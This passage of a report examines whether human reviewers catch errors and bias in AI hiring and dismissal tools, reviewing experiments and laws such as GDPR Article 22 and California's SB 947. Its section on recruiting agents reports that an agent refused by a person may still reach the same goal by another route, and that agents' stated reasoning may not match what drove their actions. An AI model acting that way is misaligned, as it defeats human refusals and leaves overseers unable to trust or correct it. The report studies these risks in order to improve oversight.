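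An employer could also save time by reviewing only some of the dismissals. Suppose a rule selects 100 of the 500 flags, including 35 of the 50 mistaken ones. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 50 hours instead of 250. But 15 people would lose their jobs by mistake without anyone opening their files, in addition to any whose cases the reviewer misjudged.

### Agents that act in many small steps

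A ranking system gives a recruiter one list to review. A recruiting agent is software that works in many steps, choosing each one based on what it has found so far. It might search for candidates, filter them, ask for missing details and write to those it ranks highest. Zhao and Wei distinguish agents by whether they may only observe, may make recommendations, may prepare an action for a person to approve, or may carry it out themselves.

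If a person approves only the final action, she may be too late to correct an earlier mistake. Zhao and Wei imagine an AI agent searching for a senior engineer, which might turn the employer's preference into a strict requirement or exclude people because information about their right to work is missing. A recruiter who then sees only a draft message to the remaining candidates can improve the wording, but she cannot restore candidates she doesn't know were excluded. Zhao and Wei call this "decorative approval". They propose showing her the pool of candidates, the filters, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty, but have not tested this.

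Asking the recruiter to approve every step would give her too much to review. If an agent took 40 steps for each of the bank's 400 applicants, she would receive 16,000 requests. Even at five seconds each, answering them would take 22 hours.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that people who face repeated approval requests can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. To judge each request properly, reviewers have to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, and consider what might go wrong next. Agents produce this information faster than they can read it. An agent's account of its reasoning may not help, because it does not always reflect what led to the action.

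In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what agents did because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the study, repeated approval may be a sign of habit rather than growing trust. Even when a person refuses a request, the agent may find another way to reach the same goal. If a recruiter refused to let an agent reject applicants who had taken a career break, the agent might still rank them lower for having less recent experience. The study did not cover recruiters, but they too have to work quickly through repetitive decisions.

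One response is to ask for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. The document also cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents do more without approval but interrupt them more often.

For human approval to work in recruitment, the software has to identify which steps have a high impact. Sending a message to one candidate may seem to need approval because someone outside the company will see it. A filter that removes 5,000 applicants may look routine, even though it affects far more people.

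## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

In most experiments, people who review an AI's recommendations correct some of its mistakes but let many others through. These experiments usually rely on invented hiring tasks, because employers rarely let researchers see their records. Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI at the University of Washington, calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible" in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

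One advantage of an invented task is that the researchers decide which mistakes the AI makes, so unlike most employers, they know what a reviewer should have caught.

### Reviewers who follow a biased AI

Caliskan's team ran what it describes as the largest experiment so far on how people work with a racially biased AI. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations. (A different Wilson audited pymetrics.)

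Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of groups such as a Black student association. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to favour one racial group by choosing two people from it and one from the other.

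Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White applicants, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the simulated AI recommended every qualified applicant from one group and nobody from the other.

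The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
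| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference without the AI, but copied the moderately biased AI almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but their choices still moved about four-fifths of the way from an even split to the AI's recommendations. The results were similar for low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper and usher. Participants favoured White applicants for these jobs in 85% of shortlists when the AI recommended only White applicants, and in 14% when it recommended no White applicants.

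A reviewer would have struggled to notice the moderate bias from a few cases, and each participant saw only one vacancy with it. Suppose a reviewer fills four vacancies and the AI favours White applicants in three. An unbiased AI would favour them at least that often 31% of the time, so she has little reason to be suspicious. If the AI favoured White applicants in 15 of 20 vacancies, chance would be a poor explanation, because an unbiased AI would favour them at least that often only 2% of the time.

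The task also gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI, because the four main applicants were equally qualified. Accepting a suggestion to break a tie is reasonable in a single case, and the harm appears only when the suggestions keep favouring the same group. The experiment therefore shows how reviewers can pass on an AI's bias, but not whether they would notice an AI passing over a clearly better applicant.

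A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted strongly towards non-White applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only them. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise familiar kinds of bias more easily. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are better treated as ideas for further research than as firm results.

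The study also examined a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Some participants took the test before reading any CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

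That result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks affected choices differently for high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The 13% also combines choices made with and without a biased AI, so it does not establish that the test helped people resist the AI's bias. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices either.

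Real recruiters might do better than these participants, who were members of the public paid a flat $8.65. Participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of the trials, which the researchers discarded. But participants with more hiring experience did not appear to resist the AI any better, and many recruiters also have only a minute or so for each CV.

### When the AI is fair and the reviewer is not

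The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either for a job or for a loan.

The applicants were real people. For the hiring task, they had already spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. For the lending task, they had received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. In the hiring task, professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had solved more sums, so they had a reason to choose well.

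The researchers compared three groups:

- 460 professionals had no AI.
- 474 had a "fair" AI, which used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score.
- 477 had a "generic" AI, which also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so a professional could see that one applicant had two plus signs for being a man and another had two minus signs for being a woman.

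The warning made no visible difference. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They had favoured women over men without AI, but with the generic AI they favoured men over women and also discriminated against Italians.

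But these professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

The bias got through because the professionals did not disagree with the AI specifically when it discriminated. They behaved more like Reviewer B in the earlier example, who overrode flags at random, than like Reviewer A, who studied the files. An employer that looked only at how often they disagreed with the AI would have thought they were very independent.

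The fair AI removed the preference for women from the final choices, but the bias over nationality remained. Before the task, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

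An employer that audits only the software would miss this problem. A bias audit of the fair AI would have found that it ignored nationality, but an Italian applicant could still have lost the job because she was Italian.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals. They generally saw their role as representing their employer, and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers may not represent their profession, but their answers suggest why a reviewer might notice discrimination and still accept it. In the experiment, the generic AI was also slightly more accurate than the fair one, so a professional could lose money by correcting its bias.

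EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first claim fits the results well, but the second is true only in a limited sense. The professionals carried the generic AI's bias into their decisions, but they followed the AI so loosely that they probably weakened its bias. An employer that let the generic AI decide alone would have discriminated more against women.

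The setting was also artificial. The professionals knew six facts about each applicant, and the AI used all or most of them. The professionals could not phone a referee or ask a follow-up question, though many interviewees thought that being able to do so gave people an advantage over software.

### Does better software make reviewers careless?

A reviewer might be more attentive if she expected to find mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea mathematically and then tested it on recruiters.

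In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and checking a file costs her some smaller amount of effort, C. The AI's output tells her how likely it is that the applicant is good enough, a probability p. She can accept what the AI suggests or pay C to find out the truth. She checks only when the risk of being wrong is greater than the cost:

check the file if C < p < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI's output implies that an applicant is 70% likely to be good enough, the reviewer checks, because she would otherwise have a 30% chance of making a mistake. If it implies 95%, she accepts the applicant without checking and is wrong one time in 20.

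A more accurate AI gives more of these confident answers, so the reviewer checks fewer files and misses the mistakes in the rest. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions when its accuracy is between useless and perfect. The reviewer makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she checks everything, or with a perfect one, even though she checks nothing.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online platform. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software job and had to pick out the people with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters a perfect AI, a better AI, a weaker AI or none, and told those with an AI roughly how often it was right. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback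 on their decisions.

The table shows approximate results for the remaining 32 applications. The last two columns add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
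| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, and were much less likely to follow the AI's advice. This supports the claim that people pay less attention when they trust the software more. The two groups did not clearly differ on a second measure of effort, the number of times they clicked to reveal more information.

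The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap between 74% and 75% could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer only on a ten-point scale that combined whether a decision was right with how confident the recruiter was, and that result was borderline statistically significant.

The table also shows that human review made the better AI's results less accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that this AI would have been right 85% of the time without review, compared with 74% when a recruiter reviewed it. In every 100 applications, the recruiters must have overridden about 11 more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. Even recruiters whose AI never made a mistake, and who had been told that it was almost always right, overrode it about 15% of the time.

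Collins concludes that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions for the better AI gave a higher number but also used warmer language, for example saying that the company was "very pleased" with its choices rather than "pleased", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. He is more confident about the results for time and effort.

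The experiment also violated an important assumption of the model, that a reviewer who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, less often than even the weaker AI. If careful reading of a CV reveals little about mathematical ability, a more attentive recruiter will not do much better.

Compared with novices, more experienced recruiters seemed to gain more from the weaker AI and do worse with the perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their habit of thinking for themselves. But the differences are small compared with their margins of error, and the later University of Washington study found no sign that hiring experience changed how people responded to a biased AI.

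### Managers who overruled a job test

Recruiters in a real company usually know more than those in an experiment. They can interview applicants, and they know the job and the team. If this extra information helps, their overrides should lead to better hires.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) tested this in *Discretion in Hiring*, using records from 15 companies that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies had introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating, which managers could consider or ignore.

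The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Workers hired after a company introduced it stayed significantly longer than those hired before, after adjusting for differences between places and periods. This mattered because half of all workers left within 99 days, and they spent their first weeks in paid training. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

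The researchers then looked at what happened when managers disagreed with the test. They counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow-rated applicant while a green-rated one went without a job, or a red-rated applicant over a yellow- or green-rated one. Their data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

The researchers found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. The exceptions did not appear to bring in more productive workers either, although the researchers could measure productivity for only about a quarter of hires. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

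Managers may have good reasons for some exceptions and poor reasons for others, but the study measures only the overall effect. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, "not only because they have superior private information".

The study could make managers look worse than they were, because the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If an applicant with a green rating turned the job down and the manager then hired one with a yellow rating, the study would count this as an exception. The researchers also did not assign managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. They tried to account for both problems, but an experiment would give stronger evidence.

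For an employer today, the study's main strength is that it followed real managers and workers. But its measure of a good hire, how long the worker stayed, is narrow. If a manager overruled the test to give low-scoring applicants a fairer chance and those workers left early, the decision would count as a mistake. The test was also a fixed questionnaire, not a language model reading CVs, so managers today may be reviewing different kinds of errors.

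### A recent trial with real applicants

Employers can also have an AI gather information and a person judge it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement with a recruitment company and 70,000 applicants. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters evaluated the interview and decided whom to hire based on it and a standardised test.

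The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews did, although professional recruiters had expected them to lead to worse outcomes. If human interviews led to offers for 100 applicants, AI interviews would lead to offers for about 112 in a group of the same size.

The trial is much larger and more realistic than the experiments above, but it did not test whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. The AI asked the questions and did not recommend whom to hire, so the recruiters had no score or recommendation to defer to or override. A rise in offers also does not by itself prove that the recruiters made better decisions. The trial does, however, show that people can keep the final decision in a hiring process that makes heavy use of AI without having to check the AI's judgement.

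### When people and AI do better together

Research outside hiring shows more clearly when a reviewer is likely to help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many kinds of task and compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This shortfall was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, such as sorting cases into categories. Results were more promising in tasks where people had to create something, such as a piece of writing.

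When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment fit this pattern. They were right 72% of the time on their own and only 74% of the time with the better AI, which was right 85% of the time by itself. The weaker AI was barely more accurate than the recruiters, and their accuracy changed little when they used it.

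An employer cannot apply this rule mechanically, because it first has to know whether the system or the recruiter is more accurate. The imagined bank would need to know how its applicants would have performed in the job. The employer also has to decide what counts as accuracy, since a system may predict performance better than a recruiter on average and still treat one group unfairly.

### What reviewers can add

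The strongest argument for human review is that reviewers can find information the system does not have. In all three hiring experiments, however, participants had much the same facts as the AI, like a warehouse reviewer who sees a worker's missed targets but is not allowed to ask whether her scanner was broken. The experiments are a good test of whether people can spot a biased or inaccurate recommendation by rereading the same file, but they are weak evidence of what a reviewer could find out by asking someone.

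*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how child protection hotline workers in Pennsylvania used software that scored the risk to a child. The workers also had the caller's account of what had happened. For a time, a technical fault made the software show the wrong score for some children. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

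These were experienced staff making real decisions, and no researcher had planted the mistakes. But a small, uniform bias against a group does not make a score look odd beside the rest of the file, as a fault in the data may.

The Michigan fraud findings described earlier are weaker evidence in the same direction. Findings that a person had reviewed were wrong less often than the rest, but still almost half the time.

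Reviewers may also do better when they realise an AI is biased. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates. Participants relied less on a biased AI if they noticed its bias. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did not follow the generic AI any less after a direct warning. Knowing about a bias may help only if reviewers also believe that correcting it is their job.

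The case against the managers Hoffman and colleagues studied is harder to answer, because many of them had information from interviews and CVs that the test lacked. One possible explanation is that some kinds of extra information are more reliable than others. A scanner's repair record can show that a productivity figure is wrong, but a manager's impression from an interview may reflect whether she likes the applicant more than how long he will stay.

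### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. He argued that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they cannot, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems. Promising human oversight gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person in charge of the final decision.

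The hiring experiments largely support the first step. Participants copied moderate racial bias almost exactly, and professionals discriminated against women after a warning that the AI might lead them to do so. The hotline study is the main exception and suggests that "cannot" is too strong. People can catch some errors, especially if they have independent information about the case, but they are much less reliable at catching a small bias spread across many cases.

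None of these experiments tests the second step, which would require finding out whether employers buy worse systems, or examine them less carefully, because a person will approve the results. Two examples from earlier sections are consistent with Green's argument. New York's rules can exempt an employer from a bias audit if a recruiter has enough say in the decision, even if she reads the files carelessly. Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding, even though its reviewers had already let many wrong findings through.

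Green wrote about governments, and some of his argument does not apply to employers. A public agency has to persuade voters and legislators that its system is acceptable, so a promise of human oversight can win political support. A private employer seldom needs anyone's permission to buy hiring software, but the promise may still reassure applicants or help the employer defend itself to a regulator.

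Defenders of human approval can reply that a weak check is better than none. In the University of Washington experiment, people removed about a fifth of the most severe bias, which an AI deciding alone would have passed on in full. Wilson and colleagues want to keep people in hiring decisions because people are flexible and can be held accountable. On this view, their results are a reason to give reviewers better support.

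The value of this weak check depends on what it replaces. If the system would otherwise decide alone, even an inattentive reviewer may protect some applicants from its mistakes. But if the employer never tested the system because a reviewer was in place, applicants may be worse off than with no reviewer. In the Joint Research Centre's study, for example, the professionals' review of the generic AI did not remove the gender bias from their choices, but replacing that AI with the fair one did.

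Green accepts human involvement in a decision but objects to treating it as proof that the system is safe. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight, and then to submit this case for public approval. Under the same standard, an employer that says a recruiter makes the final decision would also need to know how often its recruiters correct the system's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right.

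## What does the law require of the person who approves?

The main laws on human review regulate whether a person takes part, what she must look at, how qualified she must be and what the worker learns afterwards. None of them requires an employer to find out how often its reviewers correct the system's mistakes. Some let the employer do without a reviewer if it gives people other rights.

The table lists the laws from least to most demanding, but the order is approximate because a law can require a capable reviewer without requiring her to look at every case.

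| Law | What the reviewer must do | What the worker or applicant learns | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part, or step in later if the person asks | That the employer made a solely automated decision, and how to contest it | The ICO and courts | February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Understand and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision | If nobody does this, advance notice and an explanation on request | The state's privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
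| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Consider the relevant data, with authority and competence to change the decision | If nobody does this, the logic of the system and its likely consequences | Data protection authorities and courts | May 2018 |
| California's SB 947 | Corroborate an output on which the employer primarily relies | That software was the main basis for the decision and a person corroborated it | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | 1 July 2027 |
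| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee the system, with training, competence and authority | That the employer uses the system on them | National authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Personally take any decision to suspend or dismiss | Written reasons | Data protection authorities and courts | 2 December 2026, through national laws |

### When an employer may do without a reviewer

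Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting an applicant or dismissing a worker normally has such effects. An employer may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is rarely a safe legal basis at work, because people who need the job may not feel free to refuse.

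The contract exception matters most in recruitment. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one vacancy. The employer may be able to justify sifting them automatically because its staff could not practically read them all. It must then let applicants ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The person who might catch a mistake therefore becomes involved only after an applicant complains.

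An employer that wants to avoid Article 22 altogether has to involve a person in the decision itself. Under the guidelines, this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A recruiter at the imagined bank who clicked to reject 380 unread files would not meet this standard.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that only supplied a score. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave that person a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision,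 people would have no effective way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's ranking of job applicants. If recruiters almost never interviewed anyone below a certain score, a rejected applicant could argue that the score had decided her case, even if a recruiter signed the rejection. But the Court did not specify how closely the bank must follow the score, and a single applicant cannot see how the recruiter treated the others.

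Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the review little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the result. In separate rulings on the same day, the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set pay. It also ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain its fraud scores and the profiles it made of drivers' earnings.

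Article 22 has some force because Uber had to do more than assert that a human was involved. But the drivers waited more than two years for the ruling, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review. Later in 2023, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two of the drivers the explanation it owed them. Data protection authorities can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Article 22.

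In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an employer could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That might help employers who receive so few applications that they can't argue that reading them is impractical.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with a looser rule. Employers may now make solely automated decisions about people on most legal grounds, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers may do so in regulations.

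Employers with many applicants gain most from this change because they no longer need to pretend that a recruiter considered every file. Applicants get an honest account of how the employer rejected them, but they have to take the next step themselves. The ICO's findings on employers' privacy information suggest that many applicants may not know they can.

California's privacy regulator has more exact rules. They count a decision as involving a human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions cover most of what a reviewer needs to correct a mistake, but they do not explicitly require enough time for the review. The rules apply to larger companies and to those that handle a lot of personal information.

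If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. If she doesn't, then from 1 January 2027 the employer must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out. The employer does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer one for some tools that select applicants or allocate work, provided that they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

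New York's bias audit law sets no standard for human review, but California's rules give employers a reason to provide a capable reviewer. Even so, the regulator would have to investigate to learn whether a recruiter had analysed the files or only opened them.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have required employers to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Before those duties took effect, lawmakers replaced the law with SB 26-189, which dropped the impact assessments and kept human review.

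The new approach costs employers less and still gives individuals a way to correct errors in their own cases. But the safeguard Colorado kept is less likely than the one it dropped to detect bias against a whole group.

### What it means to corroborate a decision

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, governs how private and public employers discipline and dismiss employees. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to do either. If it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss the worker, but may still act on other evidence.

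The enacted text says the law starts on 1 July 2027, but an article in National Law Review (2026) gives 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) explains that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them unless they set their own date, which may have caused the mistake.

The reviewer may corroborate the output using the data that produced it, or other information such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The law does not require the reviewer to look for independent evidence, although the word "corroborate" suggests that it does.

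Whether the employer can use an output may depend on which evidence the reviewer checks. National Law Review gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. If the reviewer opens the personnel file and finds that the employee was on legally protected leave, the employer cannot use the output. But a reviewer who checks only the timecards will find that the employee was absent on the days the software counted. The wording appears to let her treat the output as corroborated on that basis, although dismissing someone for taking protected leave would violate other laws.

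SB 947 also does not require the reviewer to have any particular training, competence or amount of time. It bans retaliation against employees who help enforce the law, which might protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate an output. But the ban does not mention reviewers specifically, and a court would have to decide whether refusing counts as helping enforce the law.

An employer that primarily relied on a system must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her about the decision. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and explain that the employer may not retaliate. If the employee asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

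Suppose the warehouse from the earlier example dismisses a worker under these rules. She could learn that the system used her scan counts and that somebody corroborated the result. But the notice would not have to state what the reviewer checked, so she might never find out whether anyone looked at the scanner's repair record. That would make it hard for her to judge whether the review was careful.

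The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. They can also seek court orders and other remedies, including punitive damages. Once they have shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. Employers therefore have a reason to keep a record of what their reviewers did.

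A union can agree to waive SB 947 for its members, but the collective agreement must state the waiver explicitly, set the terms of work and provide protection from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that an employer needs in order to meet certain federal requirements on aircraft development, defence, space or national security.

### What lawmakers cut after the 2025 veto

SB 947 is the second version of the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. That bill covered hiring, pay, schedules, promotion and most other decisions about work. Karasik (2025) explains in *Robo Boss Rejection* that employers would have had to give at least 30 days' notice before using a system for most of these decisions. His examples of software that the bill might have covered include scheduling platforms, call analysis and training programs.

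In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as the main data for a system, because it might stop employers from rewarding good performance. He thought lawmakers should address the unfair use of ratings directly.

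The governor's remaining reason for vetoing SB 7 was that California's privacy rules would partly address the same issues. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he wanted to see how well those rules worked before signing new legislation. HR Dive (2025) reports that the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had called it the first law of its kind in the United States. He also said that management software was already causing accidental dismissals.

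The objection to notices is partly right, because workers who receive one for every scheduling and training tool may ignore the notice about the system that can get them dismissed. The argument about the privacy rules is weaker. Those rules let an employer either involve a human or give people other rights, so they do not guarantee that someone checks a dismissal before it takes effect.

McNerney's 2026 bill left out advance notice, notices to job applicants and the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings. The Assembly committee says the ban was left out in direct response to the veto. Yet the version the committee considered in June 2026 still required much more than the law Newsom signed. CalMatters recorded the amendments made in between.

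| | Before the last amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Reviewer's task | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, if necessary from the system's own data |
| What the worker can request | A copy of 12 months of her data, the system's output, the supporting evidence, the vendor's name and any completed impact assessment | A description of her data |
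| Predicting a worker's behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | No general ban, but employers may not predict and punish the exercise of legal rights |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |

Lawmakers had also already removed workers' right to sue and narrowed the circumstances in which an employer needs a reviewer. In May, *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described a bill that required "independent verification" whenever a system assisted in a dismissal or disciplinary decision. The final law requires corroboration only when the employer primarily relies on the system.

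Some descriptions of the law still reflect the broader bill. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the law requires human oversight and verification when employers use systems to "assist" in these decisions. A worker who reads this might expect a review that the law does not require her employer to provide.

Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which of these cuts won Newsom's signature. His veto message had criticised the notices and the scope of SB 7, so dropping those provisions directly addressed his objections. The committee quoted no objection from him to the independent investigation, which would have done more than any other part of the bill to make a reviewer look beyond the system's own data.

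Business groups had pressed for a narrower bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the June version would burden even the smallest employers, expose them to costly lawsuits and discourage tools that can reduce bias. Unions and privacy groups replied that employers already let software make serious decisions alone. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those managers let it decide without human input.

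If that survey is roughly right, about 12% of managers let AI make such decisions alone, and SB 947 will prohibit them from doing so for discipline and dismissal. The cuts to the bill matter more to workers whose managers already look at the software's output and usually accept it. An independent investigation would have changed the review these workers get, but a second look at the same data may not.

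### An overseer with training and authority

The EU's AI Act is clearer about who the reviewer must be. Its duties for high-risk employment systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help that person remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

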